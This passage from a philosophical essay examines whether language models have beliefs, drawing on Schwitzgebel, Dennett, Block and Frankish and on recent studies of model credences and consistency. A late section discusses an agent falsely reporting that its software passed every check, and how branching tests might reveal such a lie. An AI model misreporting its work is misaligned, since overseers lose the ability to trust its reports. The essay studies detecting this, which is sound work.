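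Geraldine, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, has a teenage son who smokes marijuana. Over lunch she sincerely denies that he does, and criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs. When her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials. She is confident of one thing in some settings and of the opposite in others, so a middling credence would not describe her. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) says much the same about a person who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often reacts as if they were not.

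A representationalist could answer that Geraldine has two conflicting representations, and that her surroundings determine which one is active. This description is also reasonable, so such cases support a dispositional account less clearly than Schwitzgebel suggests. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject his account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* and call its advantage over representationalism "alleged".

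Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial because it identifies a belief with the pattern of dispositions rather than with whatever causes the pattern. One might object that we say Joe opened the fridge *because* he believed there was beer in it, which makes the belief sound like an inner cause. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel replies that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile, although fragility is only a disposition to break.

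He also asks what we would say about an alien that recoils from plaid dungarees, refuses to buy them and thinks less of anyone who wears them, but whose brain is as unlike ours as possible. He expects most people would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If we reserved "belief" for creatures built like us and invented another word for the alien's state, we would still want a third word for what the alien shares with our friends, and that word would be the most useful.

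### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's interpretationism is also superficial in this sense, but he starts from the problem of predicting what something will do rather than from a profile. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes three strategies, which Dennett calls stances. From the physical stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes it will do what it was built or evolved to do. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

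An observer wants to predict what an antelope will do when it has not drunk all day and can see a waterhole. She first decides to treat the antelope as rational. She then works out what it ought to believe, given its senses and history, and concludes that it believes there is water ahead. Next, she works out what it ought to want, given its needs, and concludes that it wants to drink. Finally, she predicts that it will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires, which is to walk to the water. If it has also seen a lion there, she expects it to stay away.

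The strategy also works on some machines. Nobody could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents in its circuits. An opponent who knows that it is designed to play chess can infer that the move will be legal and probably good, but not which move it will be. To narrow it down, he has to consider what the computer wants to capture and what it expects him to do.

For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" really is a believer. He adds that the stance must give predictions that the physical and design stances can't feasibly give, and that the observer should not attribute beliefs more specific than her predictions need. He doesn't think that belief is just a matter of the observer's opinion, because the patterns that make the predictions succeed are really there.

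The test for belief is therefore predictive success for Dennett and matching a profile for Schwitzgebel, and the two tests can give different results. A robot that spoke and acted just like Joe but felt nothing would be a full believer for Dennett but at best an in-between case for Schwitzgebel. The intentional stance has more trouble with Geraldine, since it predicts what a rational agent would do and she is not being rational. Stephen Stich objected that people often have irrational or bizarre beliefs, which a method that assumes rationality cannot describe. Dennett replies, roughly, that where rationality breaks down, there may be no precise fact about what a person believes, and the observer has to go back to the design stance.

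### Ten dispositions towards an unsafe bridge

The table below lists ten dispositions that normally go with believing that a certain bridge is unsafe. It compares a text-only model, an agent that can search the web and make bookings but has no robot body, a dog that once fell through a loose plank on the bridge, and a person. It assumes that neither AI system has conscious experiences.

| Disposition | Kind | Text-only model | Tool-using agent | Dog | Person |
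|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the bridge is unsafe when asked | Behavioural | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contradict someone who calls it safe | Behavioural | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Warn someone who plans to cross it | Behavioural | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Look up the latest inspection report | Behavioural | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Book a delivery by another route | Behavioural | No | Yes | No | Yes |
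| Refuse to step onto it | Behavioural | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tread carefully if forced to cross | Behavioural | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conclude that a loaded lorry shouldn't use it | Cognitive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Feel afraid while crossing | Felt | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feel surprised to hear that it passed inspection | Felt | No | No | No | Yes |

If felt dispositions don't count, eight rows remain, of which the agent has six, the text-only model four and the dog two. The agent then looks like a believer, and the two dispositions it lacks both require a body that can walk. If felt dispositions count but are not essential, as Schwitzgebel holds, the agent lacks one whole kind of disposition and becomes an in-between case. If felt conviction is essential, as on a view like Declan Smithies's, neither AI system qualifies as a believer, however many other dispositions it has. The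 dog could still qualify with only three dispositions if its fear involves something like conviction.

Counting dispositions is only a rough guide, because some are more central than others and their importance depends on why someone is asking. A haulage firm that uses the agent to plan deliveries needs to know whether it will avoid the bridge, and whether it feels anything makes no difference to that. On Dennett's account, the firm can attribute the belief as soon as doing so helps it predict what the agent will do. The dog's owner can predict that the dog will stop at the first plank, but Dennett's second restriction suggests that "the bridge is unsafe" may be too specific a description of what the dog believes, since it has no opinion about lorries or inspections.

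It is less clear whether having no legs excuses the text-only model for not avoiding the bridge. Paralysis excuses a person because she would keep off the bridge if she could walk. Nobody knows what the model would do with a body until someone gives it one, and its behavior then might depend on the training that came with the body.

### Thermostats and lookup tables

If behaviour can be enough for belief, very simple machines might have beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accepted this in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He wrote that even a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or about right, though it has no beliefs about anything else, including its own beliefs. McCarthy conceded that engineers can understand thermostats perfectly well without attributing beliefs to them. He chose the example because it was simple, and he thought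 attributing beliefs would be valuable for more complicated machines that nobody fully understands.

Searle attacked this view in his article on the Chinese room. He argued that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He added that human beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and that nothing in a thermostat corresponds to these differences.

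Schwitzgebel's account easily avoids the problem, since a thermostat matches almost none of the profile for believing that a room is cold. It cannot infer that the pipes may freeze, or feel surprised to find a window open. Dennett allows that a thermostat might be a very simple believer, but he denies that it has beliefs about rooms or temperatures, because it can't tell these apart from other things. At most, he says, it believes that something is too something. But his own first restriction seems to exclude even this, because anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict its behavior from the design stance. Searle's argument is strong against a theory that makes thermostats believers in the same sense as people, but weaker against Dennett's minimal version, which treats the difference as a matter of degree.

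Ned Block's machine, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is a harder case because it has far more of the right dispositions. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store them in a machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that starts with those three lines and prints the fourth. It would converse as well as its programmers for the whole hour, whatever anyone typed. But it only looks up lines, and Block concluded that it had no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

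The most common reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a message is 100 tokens long and only ten tokens would make sense at each point, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett thinks we can learn little about minds from such impossible machines, since anything that could really hold such a conversation would need a much more efficient organisation. Block answers that a theory of what intelligence *is* should give the right result in merely possible cases too. This seems fair if the theory is meant as a definition, but less so if it is meant as a guide to recognising actual believers.

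Others accept Block's verdict on the machine and adjust their theory. They can keep dispositions as the main test and add a modest condition about inner workings, such as that the system must not get its answers from a complete list. Schwitzgebel can say that the machine lacks felt dispositions and so is at best in between believing and not believing. A strict behaviourist has to accept that the machine believes what it says. Schwitzgebel notes that on this view even a block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always acted and reacted like a believer.

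None of this gives a reason to deny beliefs to language models in particular. A model with a trillion weights is far too small to store Block's table, so it must compute most of its replies rather than look them up, as Othello-GPT computed its moves in unfamiliar games.

### Belief with an asterisk

People will want to talk about what AI systems think and know long before anyone settles whether those systems are conscious. In 2023 Schwitzgebel proposed a concept for this purpose, which he writes as "belief*". It includes the behavioural dispositions that make up belief, and any cognitive ones that can be described in terms of behaviour, but leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences.

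In his later statement of the proposal, a model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets five conditions. It consistently gives that answer when asked. It often mentions the fact when it is relevant to another topic. It rarely denies the fact, claims ignorance of it or denies what obviously follows from it. When an obvious consequence of the fact is relevant to its later answers, it usually states that consequence or enters a state that makes stating it easier. These patterns stay fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence. The conditions are deliberately vague, as they would be for a personality trait.

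Schwitzgebel judged in March 2025 that models did not generally meet the dispositional conditions for belief. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes refused to choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and, in the same reply, correctly concluded that it was cobalt. He thought that models were consistent enough about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and that the practical difficulty was finding where that consistency ends. His examples were informal and the models are now old, so measurements of newer models' coherence would be better evidence.

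In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that ChatGPT has a mind, Cappelen and Dever (2025) warn against inferring from a system's poor performance that it lacks mental capacities. Small children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts. This is a good objection to concluding from a wrong answer about manganese that a model believes nothing. But it doesn't refute Schwitzgebel's narrower claim, because steadiness is part of what belief* means. A model that wavers about cobalt therefore lacks that particular belief*, whatever else it may have.

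The wavering also differs from Ellen's. Her mistakes follow a familiar pattern. She forgets the exceptions until one comes to mind, so her listeners can predict when she will go wrong. If a model's answers vary with no recognisable pattern, even describing its belief as "in-between" barely helps us predict what it will do next.

Schwitzgebel expects the asterisk to disappear once robots are common. Suppose a nursing robot left a patient's pills in the second drawer yesterday, and someone has since moved them. At pill time the robot rolls to that drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody took the pills. People would very naturally say that the robot *thought* the pills were there, and hardly anyone would add that it only thought* so. He suggests that this may in time become what "belief" means, and that people will need other words for asking whether robots are conscious.

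### What a conversing model is doing

Frankish applies the intentional stance to chatbots. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go if she wants to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. All the answers were consistent with the first. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted them without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. From the design stance, an observer would expect suitable replies but couldn't say what they would be. On another run ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Paris, so this belief might well fail Schwitzgebel's test of steadiness.

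Intentional action also requires desires, and Frankish finds almost none to attribute to a chatbot. People tell each other things because they want to inform, warn or comfort someone, but he thinks a chatbot has no needs that such acts could serve. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves are most simply explained by a desire to play chess, with no further wish to win money or pass the time. A chatbot, he proposes, wants only to play "the chat game", in which a single player receives text and must give replies that are suitably informative, true, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules as they go, for instance by asking for fiction, which relaxes the rule about truth.

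On this account, a chatbot has many beliefs and one basic desire. It doesn't assert, advise or apologise, even when its words appear to. Someone might object that its beliefs must then be about sentences, which are the pieces of the game, and not about Balzac. Frankish suspects that both descriptions would predict its replies equally well. If so, a theorist who cares only about prediction has no reason to treat them as rivals.

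Frankish also thinks a chatbot's beliefs resemble human opinions that affect only what someone says. Dennett, for example, remembered a line about Balzac's marriage in Berdychiv from Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*. He would have bet on it in a quiz, but it had no other role in his life. People can also adopt a sentence as a premise and act on what follows from it. A man who has accepted that he should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that certain crackers contain it, will avoid the crackers. But his reasoning relies on more basic abilities that humans share with other animals, and Frankish thinks chatbots have the reasoning without these abilities.

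Frankish's argument that a chatbot has only one desire, to chat, depends on its producing only text. He points out that people's talk is part of a much larger pattern of action, which we can predict only by attributing many desires to them. An agent that repairs software shows some of that larger pattern. An observer who attributed to it only a desire to chat would find it hard to predict that it will keep changing the code until a failing test passes. By Frankish's own standard, she should probably say that it wants the test to pass. He could reply that repairing software is just another game, with commands as moves, but then it would be harder to say how playing the game differs from doing the job.

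## Whether a model's answers and choices reflect a single belief

Frankish inferred that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv from a few answers that fitted together. But he asked his questions in one conversation, where the model could draw on its own earlier replies. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used a harder test. They asked nine language models many separate questions about the same uncertain fact, and checked whether one number, interpreted as each model's degree of belief, could predict its answers.

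The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case was a short patient profile, such as a 70-year-old man with no history of diabetes or high blood pressure, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf. The model saw only what one player could see, and the unknown fact was whether a certain other player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read the materials of a social science experiment and had to judge which of two groups of participants would have the higher average result.

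Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked for an opinion, given as a probability, a choice among five probability ranges, or a rating on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. One of these left the decision to the model's own judgment, and the other 12 gave it bets, costs or a rule to follow.

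### Reading a credence off a bet

Suppose a bet pays *r* points if the patient has kidney disease and costs 1 point if he doesn't. For someone with credence *c* that he has it, the expected value of the bet is

*cr* − (1 − *c*) = *c*(*r* + 1) − 1

This is positive when *c* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). With a credence of 0.25, a bet that wins 4 gains an average of 0.25 points, so she should accept it. A bet that wins 2 loses an average of 0.25 points, so she should refuse it. If she did the opposite and cared only about points, no single credence could explain both choices.

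Smolin and Wilder worded the same decision in three ways. In some prompts they offered the model a bet, in others they told it to act if the probability reached a certain threshold, and in others they told it how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. The three versions in each row of the table should lead to the same choice.

| Points won or lost in the bet | Threshold for acting | Cost of a missed case compared with a false alarm | Choice at credence 0.25 |
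|---|---|---|---|
| Win 2, lose 1 | 33.3% | 2 times | Don't act |
| Win 4, lose 1 | 20% | 4 times | Act |
| Win 9, lose 1 | 10% | 9 times | Act |
| Win 19, lose 1 | 5% | 19 times | Act |

### Predicting choices from one number

Smolin and Wilder don't treat any one answer as the belief itself. They assume that each case has a hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, and that every answer reflects it with some noise. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula is

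logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*)

where *a*ⱼ = 1 means that the model acts (by screening the patient, for instance) and logit(*x*) is ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. The number αⱼ captures how ready the model is to act on that prompt, and βⱼ captures how sharply its choice depends on *z*. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. Suppose that this happens at *z* = 0.2, and that a patient's *z* is 0.25. If β is 1, the model will screen him 57% of the time. If β is 10, it will screen him 95% of the time, which is close to following a strict rule.

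The formula is deliberately restrictive, because a flexible enough one could summarise any behaviour with a single number, and a good fit would then not be evidence of a single belief. It requires β to be positive, so a higher degree of belief can never make the model less likely to act. It also requires the model's stated probabilities to scatter around *z*, which puts *z* on the same scale as a credence.

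The researchers estimated α and β from some of the cases and set others aside for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three opinions alone and predicted the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the opinions. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

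The most capable models scored 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and *z* explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. They were more likely to act when *z* was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy, whereas the choices of the most capable models came close to a threshold rule. Neither a second hidden number nor a more flexible curve improved the predictions.

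Smolin and Wilder then made the task harder by predicting choices of a kind, or in a domain, that they had not used to fit the formula. To do this they replaced the separate αⱼ and βⱼ with values that all the prompts shared, and put in the threshold τⱼ that each prompt implied:

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τⱼ)]

For the best models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the framing and the domain were new, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. They were considerably worse for weaker models. This is perhaps the paper's most impressive result, because an observer who had seen only bets and thresholds about werewolves and experiments could predict what the model would do about kidney patients when told how bad each error would be.

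All 16 answers respond to the same patient profile, and even a crude score that added up points for age and high blood pressure would give consistent answers. But the profiles can't explain the agreement on their own, because the weaker models were given the same ones and were far less consistent. Basing an answer on a profile also doesn't make it any less an opinion, since a doctor's opinion of a patient comes from the patient's notes too. It is more worrying that the researchers dropped any case in which a model gave an answer they couldn't parse. This removed few cases for most models, but 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

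For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance (measured above chance) that the researchers got from the full set of answers. It was a much poorer predictor for weak models.

### When the framing changes the choice

A model can be predictable without following the prompt. A person who refuses bets unless she is very sure is easy to predict, but she isn't following the rule in the table. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the threshold each prompt implied with the value of *z* at which the model switched from refusing to acting.

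In weaker models, this switching point depended on the framing. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that the prompt didn't call a bet. Framing had little effect on the strongest models. Of the three whose thresholds the researchers plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values.

The researchers don't call the framing effects irrational, since a dislike of risk could also explain why someone refuses a favourable bet. They suggest that weaker models do have degrees of belief, because the answers in every framing rise and fall with *z*, but not as probabilities the models can use in a rule. Many people can likewise be fairly sure that a restaurant is open, and show it in several ways, without being able to say what odds they would accept.

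### Whether a stated probability leaves something out

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for information that shows up in a model's choices but not in the probability it states. (Wilder co-wrote both papers.) Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% probability of heart disease. If that number reflects everything the model has gathered about them, the patients it diagnoses as ill should turn out to be ill no more often than the rest. If they are ill more often, the model's choices reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

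In symbols, once the stated belief *P*(θ | *x*) is fixed, the action *a* should be independent of the true state θ:

*a* ⊥ θ | *P*(θ | *x*)

The researchers also required that when a model states a higher probability that the patient is ill, its choices shift towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. They proved that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour could have come from a roughly rational agent who held the stated beliefs. The proof doesn't assume anything about what the agent wants, so it holds whether a model cares about points or money.

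The tests covered four medical tasks and used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models stated probabilities in one conversation and made diagnoses in another, so that neither answer could influence the other. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choices contained information that the stated probability left out, though usually only a small amount. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The models did better on the second test, where choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in only one.

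Yamin and colleagues caution that a pass would show only that the data do not rule out the reported belief, not that the model holds it. A sufficiently sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still pass.

### Whether models know why they choose

People often want to know why a decision was made, as well as the degree of belief behind it. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of options that differed in four attributes. Two drugs, for example, might each be rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Each option was better in at least one attribute, so the model always faced a trade-off. It chose an option and named the attribute that had mattered most.

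From 400 such problems per theme, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

logit(*p*) = β₀ + Σ β*d*

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *d* is A's advantage on an attribute (from −2 to 2) and β is that attribute's weight. The product β*d* shows how strongly the attribute pushes the choice towards A. With invented weights of 1 for efficacy and 1.5 for safety, a drug that is two levels better on efficacy and one level worse on safety gets +2 from efficacy and −1.5 from safety. If the other attributes are equal and β₀ is zero, efficacy drives the choice.

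On new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. But the attribute a model said mattered most matched the top attribute according to the weights only 61.0% of the time. Part of this mismatch comes from close calls, where it hardly makes sense to ask which attribute mattered most. When one attribute clearly dominated, the mismatch fell from 39% to 11%. The models also didn't name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the drug's packaging, models named packaging in about 0.3% of cases.

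In 314 cases where the stated and estimated reasons differed, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one attribute or the other. Removing the estimated reason changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the stated one. So the estimated reason was usually the better guide to what had affected the model's choice. Using Schwitzgebel's vocabulary, the researchers say the models have "superficial belief", meaning steady local priorities that the models can only partly put into words.

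Freedman and Toni's findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's because Freedman and Toni tested whether models can explain their choices, while Smolin and Wilder tested whether different answers about one fact agree. A man can be certain that he prefers one flat to another, and choose it consistently, but be wrong about whether he prefers it for the kitchen or the view. Freedman and Toni also used fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and two with 14 billion weights, so larger ones might do better.

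### Whether credences fit together and change with evidence

All of Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts concern the same fact. A believer's credences in different claims should also fit together. If a patient has a 40% chance of being a smoker, and the probability of heart disease is 30% for smokers like him and 10% for non-smokers, then the probability for him overall must be

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18

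A model that gives 0.25 when it doesn't know whether he smokes is inconsistent, even if all its decisions agree with that figure. Yamin and colleagues checked sums of this kind and found that the models made much larger errors than simple statistical predictors trained on the same data. Models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on these sums.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models' credences often break basic rules of probability when the questions are asked in separate conversations. For example, the probabilities a model gives to all the possible answers to a question may not add up to 1. Stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation. This is probably because a model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can make the next one fit. If so, coherence is partly a feature of the conversation rather than of the weights.

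Credences should also change by the right amount in response to new evidence. According to Bayes' theorem, the new odds on a claim are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone with credence 0.25 that a patient is sick has odds of 1 to 3. If she sees a test result that is four times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, her odds become 4 to 3, and her credence becomes about 0.57.

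Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from this rule, which they call the information processing gap. They compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rules of thumb often performed better on the task, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' underlying probabilities are wrong. If a model treats the test result as 12 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, when the true ratio is four, then applying Bayes' theorem exactly gives a credence of 0.8. A rule of thumb that moves the credence only part of the way could bring it closer to the correct 0.57.

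It is less clear whether better models are more coherent in these ways. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* reports that, among models from five families that had only been pre-trained, larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the theorem. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that models fail to update accurately when they answer without reasoning first, even on problems with a simple exact solution. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, found that size alone did not make a model's beliefs more stable as its context grew. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the models that received it also made more logical errors.

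These findings narrow what we can conclude from Smolin and Wilder's result more than they contradict it. A strong model's answers about whether a patient has kidney disease may all reflect one probability, even if its probabilities for kidney disease, high blood pressure and smoking are inconsistent with one another. On an interpretationist view, the single probability is enough for the model to have a belief about the patient's kidneys, but the inconsistency is a problem for the idea that it has one rational picture of the patient. People also fail many of these tests. Psychologists have known for decades that most people's probability judgements are incoherent, but we don't conclude from this that they lack beliefs.

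### The doubt that anyone is measuring credence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that language models have credences. But they argue that even if models do, the usual methods of measuring credences may not detect them.

The simplest method is to ask a model how confident it is, but because of sampling the number can vary between attempts. Researchers can ask 100 times and look at the pattern of answers, but this depends on settings the user controls, such as temperature. If a model answers "Yes" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will answer "Yes" about 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2. Changing the temperature presumably doesn't change how sure the model is. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the value developers typically use in training, and sampling from all the tokens.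 Even then, they say, researchers need some reason to think that how often a model gives an answer reflects its confidence.

The remaining method uses the token probabilities directly, adding up those of words that give the same answer, such as "Yes" and "Sure". Some probability will also go to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so a researcher might divide by the total for agreement and disagreement:

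credence = Pr(yes words) / [Pr(yes words) + Pr(no words)]

But this ignores words such as "probably" and "perhaps", which themselves express degrees of confidence. If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", it isn't obvious how to combine those probabilities with the confidence that "probably" expresses. The result can also change if she asks "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?"

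Smolin and Wilder avoid several of these difficulties. They set the temperature to 1, use many wordings, and treat each answer as a noisy sign of the credence, so one inaccurate answer doesn't matter much. Their method also provides some of the missing reason to trust stated probabilities, at least in strong models, because those probabilities predict decisions the model makes elsewhere.

Whether this answers Keeling and Street depends on what a credence is. Economists often treat credences as a convenient way to summarise consistent choices. Keeling and Street say that, on that reading, consistent choices would be the evidence to look for, and Smolin and Wilder have found it. But Keeling and Street think researchers usually mean something stronger, a real inner state that causes the behaviour. Observers calculate *z* from a model's outputs, and nobody has yet shown that the same quantity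 exists in the activations and produces the answers. Experiments like those that edited Othello-GPT's activations could help. If researchers found a direction that tracks *z*, and pushing a model's activations along it shifted all 16 answers together, that would be good evidence that the model has credences in the stronger sense.

### Which entity has the belief

Wilder asks in a blog post whether the believer is the base model, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with a whole conversation in its context. The answer affects what counts as an inconsistency. Two people can disagree without either being irrational, so if two conversations involve two different believers, contradictory answers needn't count against either of them.

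Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without asking for a probability. Because sampling is random, the five pieces of reasoning differed. The researchers then continued from the end of each piece five separate times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 25 probabilities per case, five for each piece of reasoning.

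The group an answer came from accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case. If the weights and the case wholly fixed a belief, the group should have made no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers collected answers to all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Other answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted a model's choices better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, but both gave useful predictions.

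There is some case for attributing a belief to either the model or an instance of it. The weights make all instances of a model lean the same way, much as doctors from the same medical school may lean the same way about a patient. An instance can then reason its way to a more definite opinion that other instances don't share. The distinction makes little practical difference for "Paris is the capital of France", since nearly every instance will agree. For "Jamie is a werewolf", it is more accurate to say that this instance suspects Jamie than that DeepSeek does.

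This supports Chalmers's view that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation. The hardware is a poor candidate for what the user talks to, because one machine may process many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines. But such an entity can divide in a way that people don't. When the researchers in the branching test ask for a probability five times from the same point, one thread becomes five, with a shared past and slightly different opinions. We therefore can't use our ordinary ways of counting believers to decide whether there was one believer before the split, or what became of it afterwards.

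Another candidate is the persona, which Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin discuss in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) in connection with persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. A persona does not match the other divisions, because the same helpful assistant may appear in millions of conversations, and a user can add a second character to one of them by asking the model to play a pirate.

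### Belief and role-play

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues propose that a chatbot is always playing a character, even when that character is simply a helpful assistant. On this view, we can say that the character believes something, as we might of a character in a play, without saying that the system playing it does.

In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. So the chatbot may not have settled on one object at the start, as a person would, even though everything it said suggested that it had.

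In the branching experiment, about half of the variation remained among answers that followed the same reasoning, so those instances hadn't settled on an exact probability either. But an imprecise answer can still reflect a belief. If a friend says the chance of rain is 60% and later says 70%, we would normally say that she has a vague opinion rather than none. The experiment's answers clustered around a value that also predicted the instance's decisions, whereas the possible answers in twenty questions (a pencil or a bicycle, say) have nothing in common except that they fit the clues.

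Role-play is harder to rule out when the model plays its role consistently. A model playing a doctor who thinks kidney disease is very common could give 16 consistent answers about each patient, and Smolin and Wilder's method would assign the case a high *z*. The method can't show whether that score describes the doctor character or an agent beneath it. According to Wilder, a language model may be a platform that simulates many agents with different beliefs, in which case their disagreements are harmless. It may instead be a single agent with its own beliefs beneath the personas, and then some of the disagreements show that those beliefs are confused.

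Researchers could test this by repeating the 16 prompts with several personas. If the overcautious doctor's answers predicted only other answers that the model gave as that doctor, it would be natural to attribute the belief to the persona. If the model gave the same number whatever the persona on some prompts, perhaps those with serious consequences, that would be evidence that it has an opinion of its own. The comparison with an actor may mislead, since an actor shows what she really thinks outside the theatre. Unless a model does something similar, there is little reason to say that it is only pretending to believe, because there is no other belief for it to hide.

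### Why belief matters when an agent misbehaves

Yamin and colleagues describe a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may avoid questions because they would bother the patient. A developer who sees only that it asked too few can't tell which fault to correct. If the agent's stated probabilities are a good guide to its choices, she can use them to check whether it was already nearly certain of the diagnosis.

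The difference matters still more when an agent misleads someone. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception means *knowingly* misleading another, so calling a model deceptive implies something about what it believes. A test of lying called MASK, for instance, assumes that researchers can identify a model's beliefs and compare its statements with them. Suppose an agent reports that its software passed every check when one had failed. If the agent misread the results, it made a mistake that better reading would fix, but better reading would not help if it had registered the failure and reported success anyway.

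An investigator could adapt the branching test to such a case by going back to the moment before the report and asking the agent, in many separate branches, how likely it is that every check passed, whether the software is ready to release, and whether it would bet on that. Asking a fresh copy of the model would be of limited use, because that copy hasn't done the work and may have a different opinion. If the answers suggest that the agent had low credence in what it went on to report, that is some evidence that the false report was a lie.

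This would extend the method well beyond the conditions in which it has worked. Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and they leave longer tasks to future work. An agent that is hiding something might also give the same false answer in every branch, which would look just like an honest mistake.

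## Whether belief requires a body

The best models in Smolin and Wilder's study gave consistent answers about whether a patient had kidney disease, but none of them had ever met a patient, felt ill or moved a hand. Many critics think such a system can't have beliefs, however consistent its answers are. They often object that it lacks a body, but they mean different things by this.

Some people who say that belief requires a body mean that a believer needs sensory contact with the world, now or in the past. Others mean that it must be able to act, and to find out from the results when it is wrong. Still others think that all understanding is built on bodily skills such as walking and grasping, so a system without them can't understand anything well enough to have beliefs about it. A system can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A program that monitors a security camera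 receives images but can't do anything to check them. An agent that repairs software can run a test and discover that its diagnosis was wrong, though it has no eyes or limbs.

### Symbol grounding and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could come to mean anything to the computer itself. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who speaks no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads her to more strings, and she never learns what things they stand for.

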